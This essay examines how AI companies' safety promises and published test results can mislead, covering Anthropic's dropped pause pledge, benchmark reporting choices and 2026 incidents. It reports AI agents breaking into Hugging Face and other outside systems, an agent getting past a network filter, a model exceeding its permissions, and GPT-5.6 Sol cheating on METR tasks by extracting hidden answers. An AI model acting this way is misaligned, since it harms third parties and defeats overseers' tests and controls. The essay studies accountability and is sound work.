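### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023 grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more capable models. If the company couldn't meet the level a model required, the policy said, in the wording thezvi reprints, "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a softer version, in which the system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause in training.

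The policy always included an exception, which Anthropic broadened over time. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, that the 2023 exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed or was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

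OpenAI added a similar escape clause to its safety framework in April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met these conditions. Such a clause is more honest than a promise with a hidden exception, but when several companies have one, a lapse by the least careful company can allow all the others to relax their requirements.

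On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, which dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

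Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Governments had moved slowly, and a single company might be unable to build the safeguards for the most capable models. Anthropic had also found its danger thresholds much harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But a long laboratory trial hadn't shown that the risk was high, and more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish.

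By the test above, the argument from competition looks like time inconsistency, because Anthropic knew in 2023 that rivals might not stop and gave itself a way out of the promise for that reason. The difficulty of applying the thresholds looks more like a discovery. Anthropic also said it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it paused and less careful rivals didn't. It withdrew the promise before it became difficult to keep, which was more candid than waiting until it had to break it.

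Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, and its own are worse. Neither situation covers a close race against a careless competitor. Anthropic now promises to pause mainly when it would give up little by pausing, which makes the promise easier to believe but much less reassuring. Anthropic also decides for itself whether either situation has arisen.

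Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard already in place. Anthropic has kept revising the policy. It lists three further versions between 2 April and 26 May 2026, each with a marked-up comparison, and version 3.4 followed in July.

### Scoring the promises to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as testing, the security of model weights and public reporting. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the text into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for answers in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 company-question pairs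 and agreed on 363 (about 76%). The whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, Anthropic had 24, and Apple came last with 4. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero for the security of their model weights. The average for that commitment is 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the main text. The higher figure can't be right, because none of the other five companies got more than two of the three points, which limits the average to about 21%.

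A zero in this study means that Wang and colleagues found no public proof that a company had kept its promise. The company may still have kept it, because only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and some companies may have good security that they prefer not to describe.

The points companies did get are also fairly weak evidence. Meta got one for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Several companies passed the questions on watermarking because they made no audio or image models. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, yet at the end of that year it got the point for advancing AI safety research.

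The scores are also not evidence that the commitments changed anyone's behaviour. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but they had commercial reasons to do so anyway. Only Anthropic and OpenAI could show that they had a way to share non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

The commitment on public reporting had no deadline. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, its name for a system card, and didn't publish a report until some weeks later. Google had called the release experimental, according to TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025). In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model (TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025)).

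OpenAI had a reasonable argument under the White House text, which in its first version covered only models more powerful than any then available. Google's explanation is weaker, because the public could already use the model. Companies made a second set of commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, but these didn't settle the matter either. The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, and anyone could check whether they met that deadline. They also promised to be open about how they applied the frameworks, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information.

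### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work. Time inconsistency alone can't explain this, because it would lead every developer to keep going during a close race.

In July a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. On 18 August OpenAI said that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments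 for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped again in September. On the 20th, an agent in training got past a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards. Days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it didn't reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

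These decisions would be good evidence of the companies' intentions if they were costly signals, meaning actions too expensive for an insincere company to take. The August pauses probably weren't costly signals, because even a careless company would have had reason to stop. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, and another break-in could have meant lawsuits and lost customers. If, for example, 90% of careful companies and 60% of careless ones would pause after a publicised break-in, seeing a pause should multiply a reader's odds that the company is careful by only 1.5. If 20% of careful companies and 2% of careless ones would pause with no incident at all, seeing that kind of pause should multiply the odds by 10.

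The September pause was broader and had no end date, so it was probably more expensive, but it also followed an incident. The shelved release is better evidence because OpenAI found the fault in its own tests and gave up a product launch. But a model that exceeds its permissions is a bad product and could bring lawsuits, so a company that cared only about profit might have shelved it too. Cancelling a public release also doesn't stop a company from using the model internally.

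Anthropic paused some training about six months after it dropped its pledge to pause, so it can pause without a binding rule. After Anthropic dropped the pledge, thezvi wrote that he would admit he was wrong if it ever paused for an extended period at significant sacrifice. This pause probably doesn't meet that standard, because it lasted several weeks and affected only some training environments.

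### Should a company be able to revise its promises?

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, and had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He defends the change, in a personal capacity, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He writes that a large voluntary pause was never a main goal. He wanted the policies to make companies work harder on safeguards, to test practices that regulators could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. Those purposes only require that a company find it embarrassing to miss a public target. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself more tightly.

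Karnofsky argues that nobody can predict well enough which rigid promises will turn out well. A bad one takes staff away from more useful work, and people who think a rule is unreasonable tend to follow its letter and ignore its purpose. He thinks the old policy worked when its targets were ambitious but achievable. It led Anthropic to make its models much harder to trick into helping with biological weapons. But the policy also seemed to require protection against state-backed hackers, perhaps within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that without a pause that might last years.

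He also argues, more troublingly, that a strict promise about future conduct can make a company's statements about the present less reliable. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to slow down or stop if it declared that a model had crossed certain thresholds. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

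Critics reply that people had relied on the promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In comments that thezvi reprints, Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and agrees that Anthropic was right to drop it, but he thinks the company should still be held accountable for breaking its promise. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky says he has seen few specifics about who promised what and who made important decisions because of those promises. One commenter there writes, "That's not how commitments work," sharing thezvi's objection that Anthropic can change the policy at any time.

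Version 3.0 does little to address that objection. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose directors. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning.

Karnofsky makes a good case that the old promise was a bad one, but his argument about pressure also suggests a different remedy. The pressure arose because the company that would bear the losses from a pause also decided whether its models had crossed the threshold. Letting an outside judge decide could have relieved much of that pressure without changing the promise. Anthropic says there are no well-established organisations for reviewing its risk reports, and there are probably none for judging thresholds either. Williams and Freund answer that Anthropic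 could help create such organisations by committing to work with them. They were unhappy with the new policy at first and came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep, but they note that the company will largely be assessing itself.

### What makes a promise checkable

To check a promise, an outsider needs to know how much the company will do, by when, and measured against what. Someone outside the company also has to judge the result, and breaking the promise has to have consequences for the company.

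| Promise | Amount | Date | Measured against | Judge | Stated cost of breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023: compute for alignment | 20% | Over four years | Compute "secured to date", total not given | None | None |
| Anthropic, 2023: pause without safeguards | A full stop | When safeguards fall behind | The required safety level | Anthropic | None |
| White House, 2023: secure model weights | None | None | None | None | None |
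| Anthropic, 2026: publish risk reports | One report | Every three to six months | The calendar | Anyone, plus a yearly outside review | None |

The last promise is the least dramatic and by far the easiest to check. Anthropic published its February and August 2026 reports on schedule, but that doesn't show the reports were good. Karnofsky admits that nothing in the policy forces them to be, and hopes that comparison with other companies' reports will. Similarly, the yearly outside review covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether those procedures made anyone safer.

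OpenAI could have made its 2023 pledge checkable with a few more sentences. It could have stated how many chip-hours it had under contract on 5 July 2023, and promised to use at least a twentieth of that total on a published list of alignment projects in each of the next four years. A named auditor could have reported the amount used every July, given a reliable way to measure compute. OpenAI could have paid a fixed sum into a fund it didn't control for each year it fell short. People would still have argued about which projects counted as alignment, but far less than they did.

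Wang and colleagues recommend that each promise to a government state its goal and the evidence that would show the company had met it. They also suggest that companies report on their progress after six months. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or spending on its safety goals. It may become easier to find people who can judge whether companies have met such commitments if Anthropic and OpenAI keep their September 2026 promise to let outside evaluators work inside the companies.

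The penalty for breaking a promise is the hardest part to supply voluntarily. The company in the opening example would keep its promise in a close race only if breaking it cost more than $3 billion, and few companies will volunteer for such a penalty while their rivals face none. Karnofsky himself agrees that "We can't leave this up to the companies."

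## How published test results can mislead

Test results should be easier for outsiders to check than promises, because they describe something that has already happened, but they can mislead even when every number is true and every choice behind them is reasonable. The developer picks the test, the version of the model, the tools and the scoring rule, decides how high a score would be worrying, and leaves most of the details out of the system card. Readers can overestimate or underestimate a model's abilities as a result, because a company usually wants high scores on tests that customers care about and low scores on tests of dangerous abilities.

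### Choosing the test

OpenAI launched its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens by calling the model "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and soon cites three tests on which it scored 98% or more. A table much further down includes less flattering results. On one version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one number, Astra scored 61.2, compared with 60.9 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 65.7 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Astra scored 57.2% and Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%.

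OpenAI published all of these figures, and Astra led on many other tests in the table. But whether it was the most intelligent model depended on which tests a reader counted, and the opening paragraph mentioned only tests where it came first.

### The version of the model, with and without safeguards

Developers often test a different model from the one customers use. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI had switched off the model's production safeguards for the test. The released version refuses such requests. A footnote explains that some of the scores OpenAI lists for Claude Fable come from Mythos, a version with fewer safeguards. In 2025, critics accused Meta of a less open substitution, saying its published Llama 4 results came from an internal build instead of the public one, according to TNW's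 *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should test models both before and after adding safeguards, because either result alone can mislead. Tests without safeguards show what someone could do with stolen model weights or after getting around the filters, while tests with safeguards show what an ordinary customer can get when the filters work.

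Suppose a model gives useful answers to 80% of questions about making a weapon, and filters cut that to 2%. If the developer publishes only the 2% figure, readers may think the model knows little, when their safety depends entirely on the filters. That figure also doesn't measure the risk from people with unfiltered access, such as Anthropic's contractors, who used its models for eleven months without the biological filters. If the developer publishes only the 80% figure, readers may want to ban a product that, with its filters, rarely helps anyone do harm.

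Testing models with or without safeguards also affects how they compare. On OpenAI's internal safety test for agents that operate a computer, Sol misbehaved in 22.0% of cases and Astra in 2.4%, which makes Astra look about nine times safer. With an automatic reviewer that can block an agent's actions, the rates were 4.3% and 1.8%, so Astra looks only a little more than twice as safe. The second comparison is more useful for judging the products, but it is weaker evidence about the models themselves because the rates also depend on the reviewer.

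Safeguards can also cause tests to understate a model's knowledge. OpenAI left Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three tests in biology and medicinal chemistry because the models refused most of the questions. If OpenAI had counted refusals as wrong answers, the models would have scored low regardless of their knowledge.

Bowen and colleagues examined company disclosures in early 2025 and found that companies rarely tested both versions of a model, used no standard methods, and often reported results too vaguely to guide policy. OpenAI's computer-use figures for Astra improve on those disclosures, but only for one kind of risk.

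### How hard the testers tried

The right version of a model can still score badly if testers don't get its best performance out of it. They may leave out a tool the model needs or mark an answer wrong because of its format. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) compared some companies' scores with those that outsiders got from the same models.

On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6, while METR had got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic then reported 0.24 for its next model, Sonnet 3.7, so the gap between the two groups of testers was ten times as large as the gap between the two models. Anthropic did warn that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. The difference was even larger when other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation,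 and the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman doesn't think Meta's model was dangerous, but Meta's tests couldn't have shown that it was safe.

The number of attempts can matter just as much. Google DeepMind originally reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. For example, if a model has a 15% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.85⁸, or about 73%. The single-attempt figure is more useful for judging an agent that works unsupervised and gets one chance, and the higher figure for judging what a person can do if they can try repeatedly and recognise a good answer.

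These examples show how large the gaps can be, but not how common large gaps are, because Stein-Perlman chose them to make his point. He wrote that nobody could do a systematic comparison from public information.

### Tools and settings

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional puzzle games that a model has to learn without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, scores models by how few actions they need compared with people. In July 2026 OpenAI was surprised that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8%. The company looked for the cause in the harness, which is the software around a model and controls what the model remembers and which tools it can use.

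The official harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI's products keep the reasoning and summarise old material. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with those two settings.

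ARC Prize therefore tested Astra in September with both kinds of harness and published every result. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's best scores on the non-public games were 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the one that used OpenAI's memory features. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% using the second harness.

Both scores are legitimate. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal conditions, which makes comparisons between companies fairer. The other harness is closer to what OpenAI's customers would use. But OpenAI's claim that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 was true only with OpenAI's memory features. With the standard harness, Astra got less than two-thirds of a perfect score.

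OpenAI's table also puts Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. OpenAI noted in a footnote that Astra ran on OpenAI's own harness, but many news outlets repeated the comparison without the footnote, including TNW, which later corrected itself. On the standard harness, Astra's score was eight times Sol's, compared with thirteen times in the table. If OpenAI's settings had helped Sol as much on the non-public games as on the public ones, Sol would have scored about 22%, and Astra's score would have been between four and five times as high. Astra scored far higher in all of these comparisons, so the table exaggerated a real improvement.

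The comparison with people is also easy to misread. ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, but this doesn't mean a typical person would score 100%. OpenAI estimated from the gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. ARC Prize credits Astra with matching human efficiency at the games, which have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of life. But ARC Prize is "not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can).

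OpenAI investigated Sol's score because it looked too low. A company has much less reason to investigate a surprisingly low score on a test of dangerous abilities, since that is the result it hoped for. This could produce the pattern Stein-Perlman found even if no one intended to deceive.

### Which score to report

A developer that runs a test several times can choose which result to publish. OpenAI reports the highest score each model got at any level of reasoning effort. If a model's expected score on a 100-question test were 50% at each of six effort levels, the best of its six scores would average about 56% because of luck. On ARC-AGI-3 the choice made little difference, because Astra's six scores with OpenAI's features were all between 96.7% and 99.9%. The choice matters more when scores are in the middle of the range, or when a developer tries many set-ups for its own model and only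 one for a rival's.

Limits on time or turns can also affect scores. OpenAI tested whether its models could exploit recent flaws in the Chrome browser, and reported scores of 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for Sol. According to a footnote, Sol's score was the result of a 300-turn limit, and Sol got 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Astra's score is about seven times Sol's first score, but only a little over three times its second.

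OpenAI changed Sol's figure to 11.5% after the launch and then considered changing it back, according to a Fortune investigation that TNW summarises. Fortune found five altered figures. Astra's reported hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. OpenAI said that most tests vary by a few percentage points from run to run. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a data company, told Fortune that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies should say what has changed when they revise a score. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, described a practice of rerunning tests under different conditions until the number improves, and complained that OpenAI's system card didn't give the number of items in the hallucination test.

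The number of test cases matters most when a company reports that something never happened. OpenAI says that Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases on a test the company designed after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Zero failures in 30 independent cases would still be compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10% at the usual 95% confidence level. With 300 cases, the limit would be about 1%.

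### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

A result can also be ambiguous when the testers have no commercial interest in it. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model can complete it half the time. Sol cheated more than any public model that METR had tested with the same harness. It extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer to one task, and used its intermediate submissions on another to learn what the hidden tests contained.

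| How METR counts a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Small differences in scoring can cause such large gaps because the time horizon depends on the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%. Suppose Sol tried ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours, solved four honestly, failed three and cheated on three. Its success rate would be 40% if METR counted cheating as failure, 57% if it left out those attempts, and 70% if it counted them as successes. The first rule puts the time horizon below 20 hours, and the other two put it above.

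Each rule for scoring attempts in which a model cheats has a flaw. Counting them as failures could understate the model's ability, because it might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

The usual rule puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. An enthusiast could have quoted the 270 hours instead, and either figure would have quoted METR accurately. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It based its conclusion that Sol wasn't far beyond other leading models mainly on long-term trends and on other test scores that OpenAI had given it. So a conclusion that seemed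 to rest on an independent test relied partly on the developer's own figures. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result.

### The missing threshold

A developer needs to know what score would be dangerous before concluding from a test that a model is safe. Stein-Perlman's main complaint in 2025 was that companies seldom said what that score was. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model had matched or beaten human experts on three of four biology tests, but OpenAI didn't explain why this fell below the threshold for danger or what result would have met it.

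Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison. Anthropic published thresholds for many of its tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant. It had also written of Sonnet 3.7 that one biology test had become so easy that it could no longer rule out danger, yet it used the test again for its next models without repeating the warning. Stein-Perlman allows that some of these decisions may have been sound, and he thought Google DeepMind's cybersecurity scores were low enough to suggest safety. He objected that readers couldn't tell which decisions were sound.

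The companies have since changed their position. Within a few months, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their strongest models might have dangerous biological abilities, and in September 2026 OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the highest cybersecurity danger level in its framework. A company that says this has to show that its safeguards work instead of explaining away high scores, so outsiders now need to know more about the filters and the security of the weights than about the biology tests. Disputes over thresholds continue, such as METR's disagreement with Anthropic about automated research.

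### Asking staff how productive they are

Companies also want to know how much their models speed up AI research, but no standard test measures this well. Anthropic surveyed its own staff about Claude Mythos Preview, a model it hadn't released to the public, and reported a productivity gain of about four times in the system card. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that this figure could mean several things.

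A reported fourfold productivity gain from an AI model could mean that the model was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast. It could also mean that the model was as useful as having four times as many employees, which is worth much less because extra people have to coordinate and some work has to happen in order. Or it could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.

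A claim that work would have taken several times as long without AI can be true even if the model adds little. Suppose an engineer works 40 hours and spends half of them on tasks where AI doesn't help. In the other 20, she uses AI to make charts that would have taken 140 hours by hand. Without AI the same work would have taken 160 hours, so she can honestly report a fourfold gain. But she would never have made most of those charts by hand, and if they are only as useful as 30 hours of her ordinary work, AI has made her week 1.25 times as productive.

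Greenblatt's own low-confidence guess was that AI was as useful as having staff work about 1.55 times as fast. If he came to believe the true figure was 4 times, his median forecast for AI that can fully automate coding would fall from four years away to about 1.3 years.

He also estimated how much overall AI progress would speed up if staff worked four times as fast. Research depends on computing power for experiments as well as staff time, so he modelled its speed as (staff speed)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45. With the same computers, research would go 4^0.55 ≈ 2.15 times as fast. He attributed two thirds of AI progress to such research and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress would be about ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓ ≈ 1.75 times as fast, close to the doubling that Anthropic treats as a danger threshold.

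Anthropic estimated that overall progress would double only with a productivity gain of about 40 times, roughly ten times the gain it observed. In Greenblatt's model, a gain of about 5.3 times would be enough. His model is also uncertain, since he considers exponents between 0.3 and 0.7 for staff speed somewhat plausible. Across that range, a fourfold speed-up would make overall progress between 1.3 and 2.1 times as fast, so the same survey answer is consistent with progress well short of doubling or slightly more than doubling.

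People's estimates of how much AI helps them also seem unreliable. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI tools. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and after the trial they thought it had cut it by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer when they could use AI.

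The trial used models from early 2025 and programmers who needed little help with their own code, so it doesn't show that Mythos Preview slowed anyone down. But the programmers had just done the work and were still wrong about whether AI had helped. Anthropic's staff were answering a vaguer question and may have spent very little time on it. Greenblatt would still like better surveys, with a precise definition and answers from employees who understand it. He would prefer that an outside body run them, but thinks Anthropic could also run useful ones.

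### A discovery with missing instructions

Companies also advertise single successes, which have no score. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that its model had found something resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind a widely used gene-editing tool. It said Claude had done this "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

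About 950 agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours and found more than 200,000 genes for enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They picked 20 for closer study, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to one of these genes, in viruses that infect bacteria.

Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. He said they hadn't published their findings but had used Claude in their research and shown it a draft manuscript. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), an article from the New York Times, reports that messages and files seem to support his account of how he used Claude. Seth Shipman,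 a bioengineer in San Francisco, said many people in the field already knew about these systems.

Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on any users' conversations, and that it knew of no published description of the system. It acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes. It claimed credit only for recognising other parts of the system, including the repeats and an extra protein. Mestre says his group had found those too, more than a year earlier. Both accounts could be true, because a few laboratories can know of a finding before anyone publishes it.

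It is harder to judge how independently Claude worked. Mestre told CNN he can't show that his work reached the model. He thinks it more likely that human experts guided the search more than the announcement implied, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five enzymes as starting examples but didn't publish their exact prompts. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas pointed out that four of the six people who wrote up the work were senior molecular biologists. With the prompts and the agents' logs, outsiders could see how much help Claude had. Only Anthropic's training records could settle whether it had learned from Mestre's drafts.

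Readers would also need to know how many similar searches had found nothing, because one success is little evidence of how often a model succeeds. The practical value of this success is still unclear, since nobody knows what the system does and other scientists hadn't reviewed the results when Anthropic announced them. Dario Amodei called the finding "preliminary" in his speech to the UN Security Council that day, but suggested it might be a new way to edit genes.

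### What a test report needs

An outsider could judge most results if the developer published these details with each one:

- what the test measures, how many items it has, and a few sample items
- which version of the model took it, how that differs from the version on sale, and the results with and without safeguards
- the harness, prompts, tools and limits, with a clear label next to any score that came from a different set-up
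- how many attempts the model had, how much effort went into improving its score, and any higher score that outsiders have got
- how the testers counted refusals, cheating and broken runs, and how much the result changes under other reasonable rules
- the average score as well as the best one, with a margin of error
- the score that would have changed the developer's conclusion, written down before the test
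- which other relevant tests the developer ran, including any that it dropped since the last model
- any later correction, with the old figure and the reason for the change

When a developer publishes survey results, it should also publish the exact question, who answered it and how long they took. When it reports a discovery, it should also publish the prompts, the logs and the number of failed searches.

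Developers could provide most of this information with little effort because they already have it. Stein-Perlman thinks it should be easy for companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, though better elicitation would take more effort. Some details, such as questions about making a weapon, could help an attacker. Bowen and colleagues propose that companies give approved government bodies their results with and without safeguards. The list of other tests is the hardest detail to confirm, because a developer can leave off a bad result and the people who know about the test usually work for the company.

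## How undisclosed facts come out

Facts a company leaves out of its reports can still reach the public through outside researchers, journalists, employees, courts and the people its models affect. In 2026, outsiders sometimes knew about a problem before the company did.

### Incidents in which AI agents entered real systems

AI agents are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. In several incidents in 2026, agents that companies were training or testing used outside computer systems without permission.

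| What the agents entered or used | Date | When the company knew | When others learned of it | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three organisations (Anthropic's agents) | From April | Late July | Public: 30 July | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to check its records |
| Three companies (Google's) | May | Unclear | Public: September | A newspaper, after which Google confirmed it |
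| DSEwiki, a dormant German wiki (OpenAI's) | 24 May to 22 June | Probably by 21 June | Public: 4 September | Outside researchers |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI's) | 18 June, US time | By 12 August | Government: 10 September. Public: 23 September | OpenAI told the government, and the prime minister told the public |
| A cryptocurrency wallet (OpenAI's) | 26 June | September | Public: October | OpenAI |
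| Hugging Face (OpenAI's) | 9 to 13 July | 20 July | Police and public: by 16 July | Hugging Face, and OpenAI identified itself on 21 July |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. The company had told the police but didn't know whose system it was. Its staff had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then used a freely available Chinese model to go through more than 17,000 recorded events.

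Fortune (2026) dates the attack to 9 to 13 July. The day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether it had affected OpenAI's data. According to OpenAI's technical report, an alert on 19 July drew attention to strange activity inside OpenAI's network, and a day later staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that OpenAI named its models as the source on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

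In its first statement, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". Many readers would have taken this to mean that OpenAI had caught the attack itself. According to its later report, the internal alert came six days after the attack had ended and initially seemed unrelated to it. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites Reuters' sources as saying that OpenAI was unaware of the attack until Hugging Face published its post. But the first statement credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its own systems, so it was at worst a mild case of selective truth.

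It is also hard to give a single date on which OpenAI "knew". By 4 July its agents had caused an outage in an internal software store, where they had been leaving messages for one another. OpenAI has since said that its security team opened an incident the next day, blocked one route the agents had used, rebuilt the store and let the tests resume. So some staff knew agents were misbehaving four days before the attack on Hugging Face began, but this doesn't show that anyone foresaw the attack.

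OpenAI knew about the wiki and chose not to announce it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by the agents and rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history. A volunteer moderator had noticed the traffic in June and started deleting the posts. On 21 June someone using OpenAI's office network browsed the site as a person would, and the posts stopped the next day. The public learned of this 75 days later.

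OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question", something to report in system cards and similar publications. It considered the wiki another instance of behaviour it had already described, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. That may be an honest account of how staff classified the episode, but a general description of such behaviour would not have told the wiki's moderators who was flooding their site.

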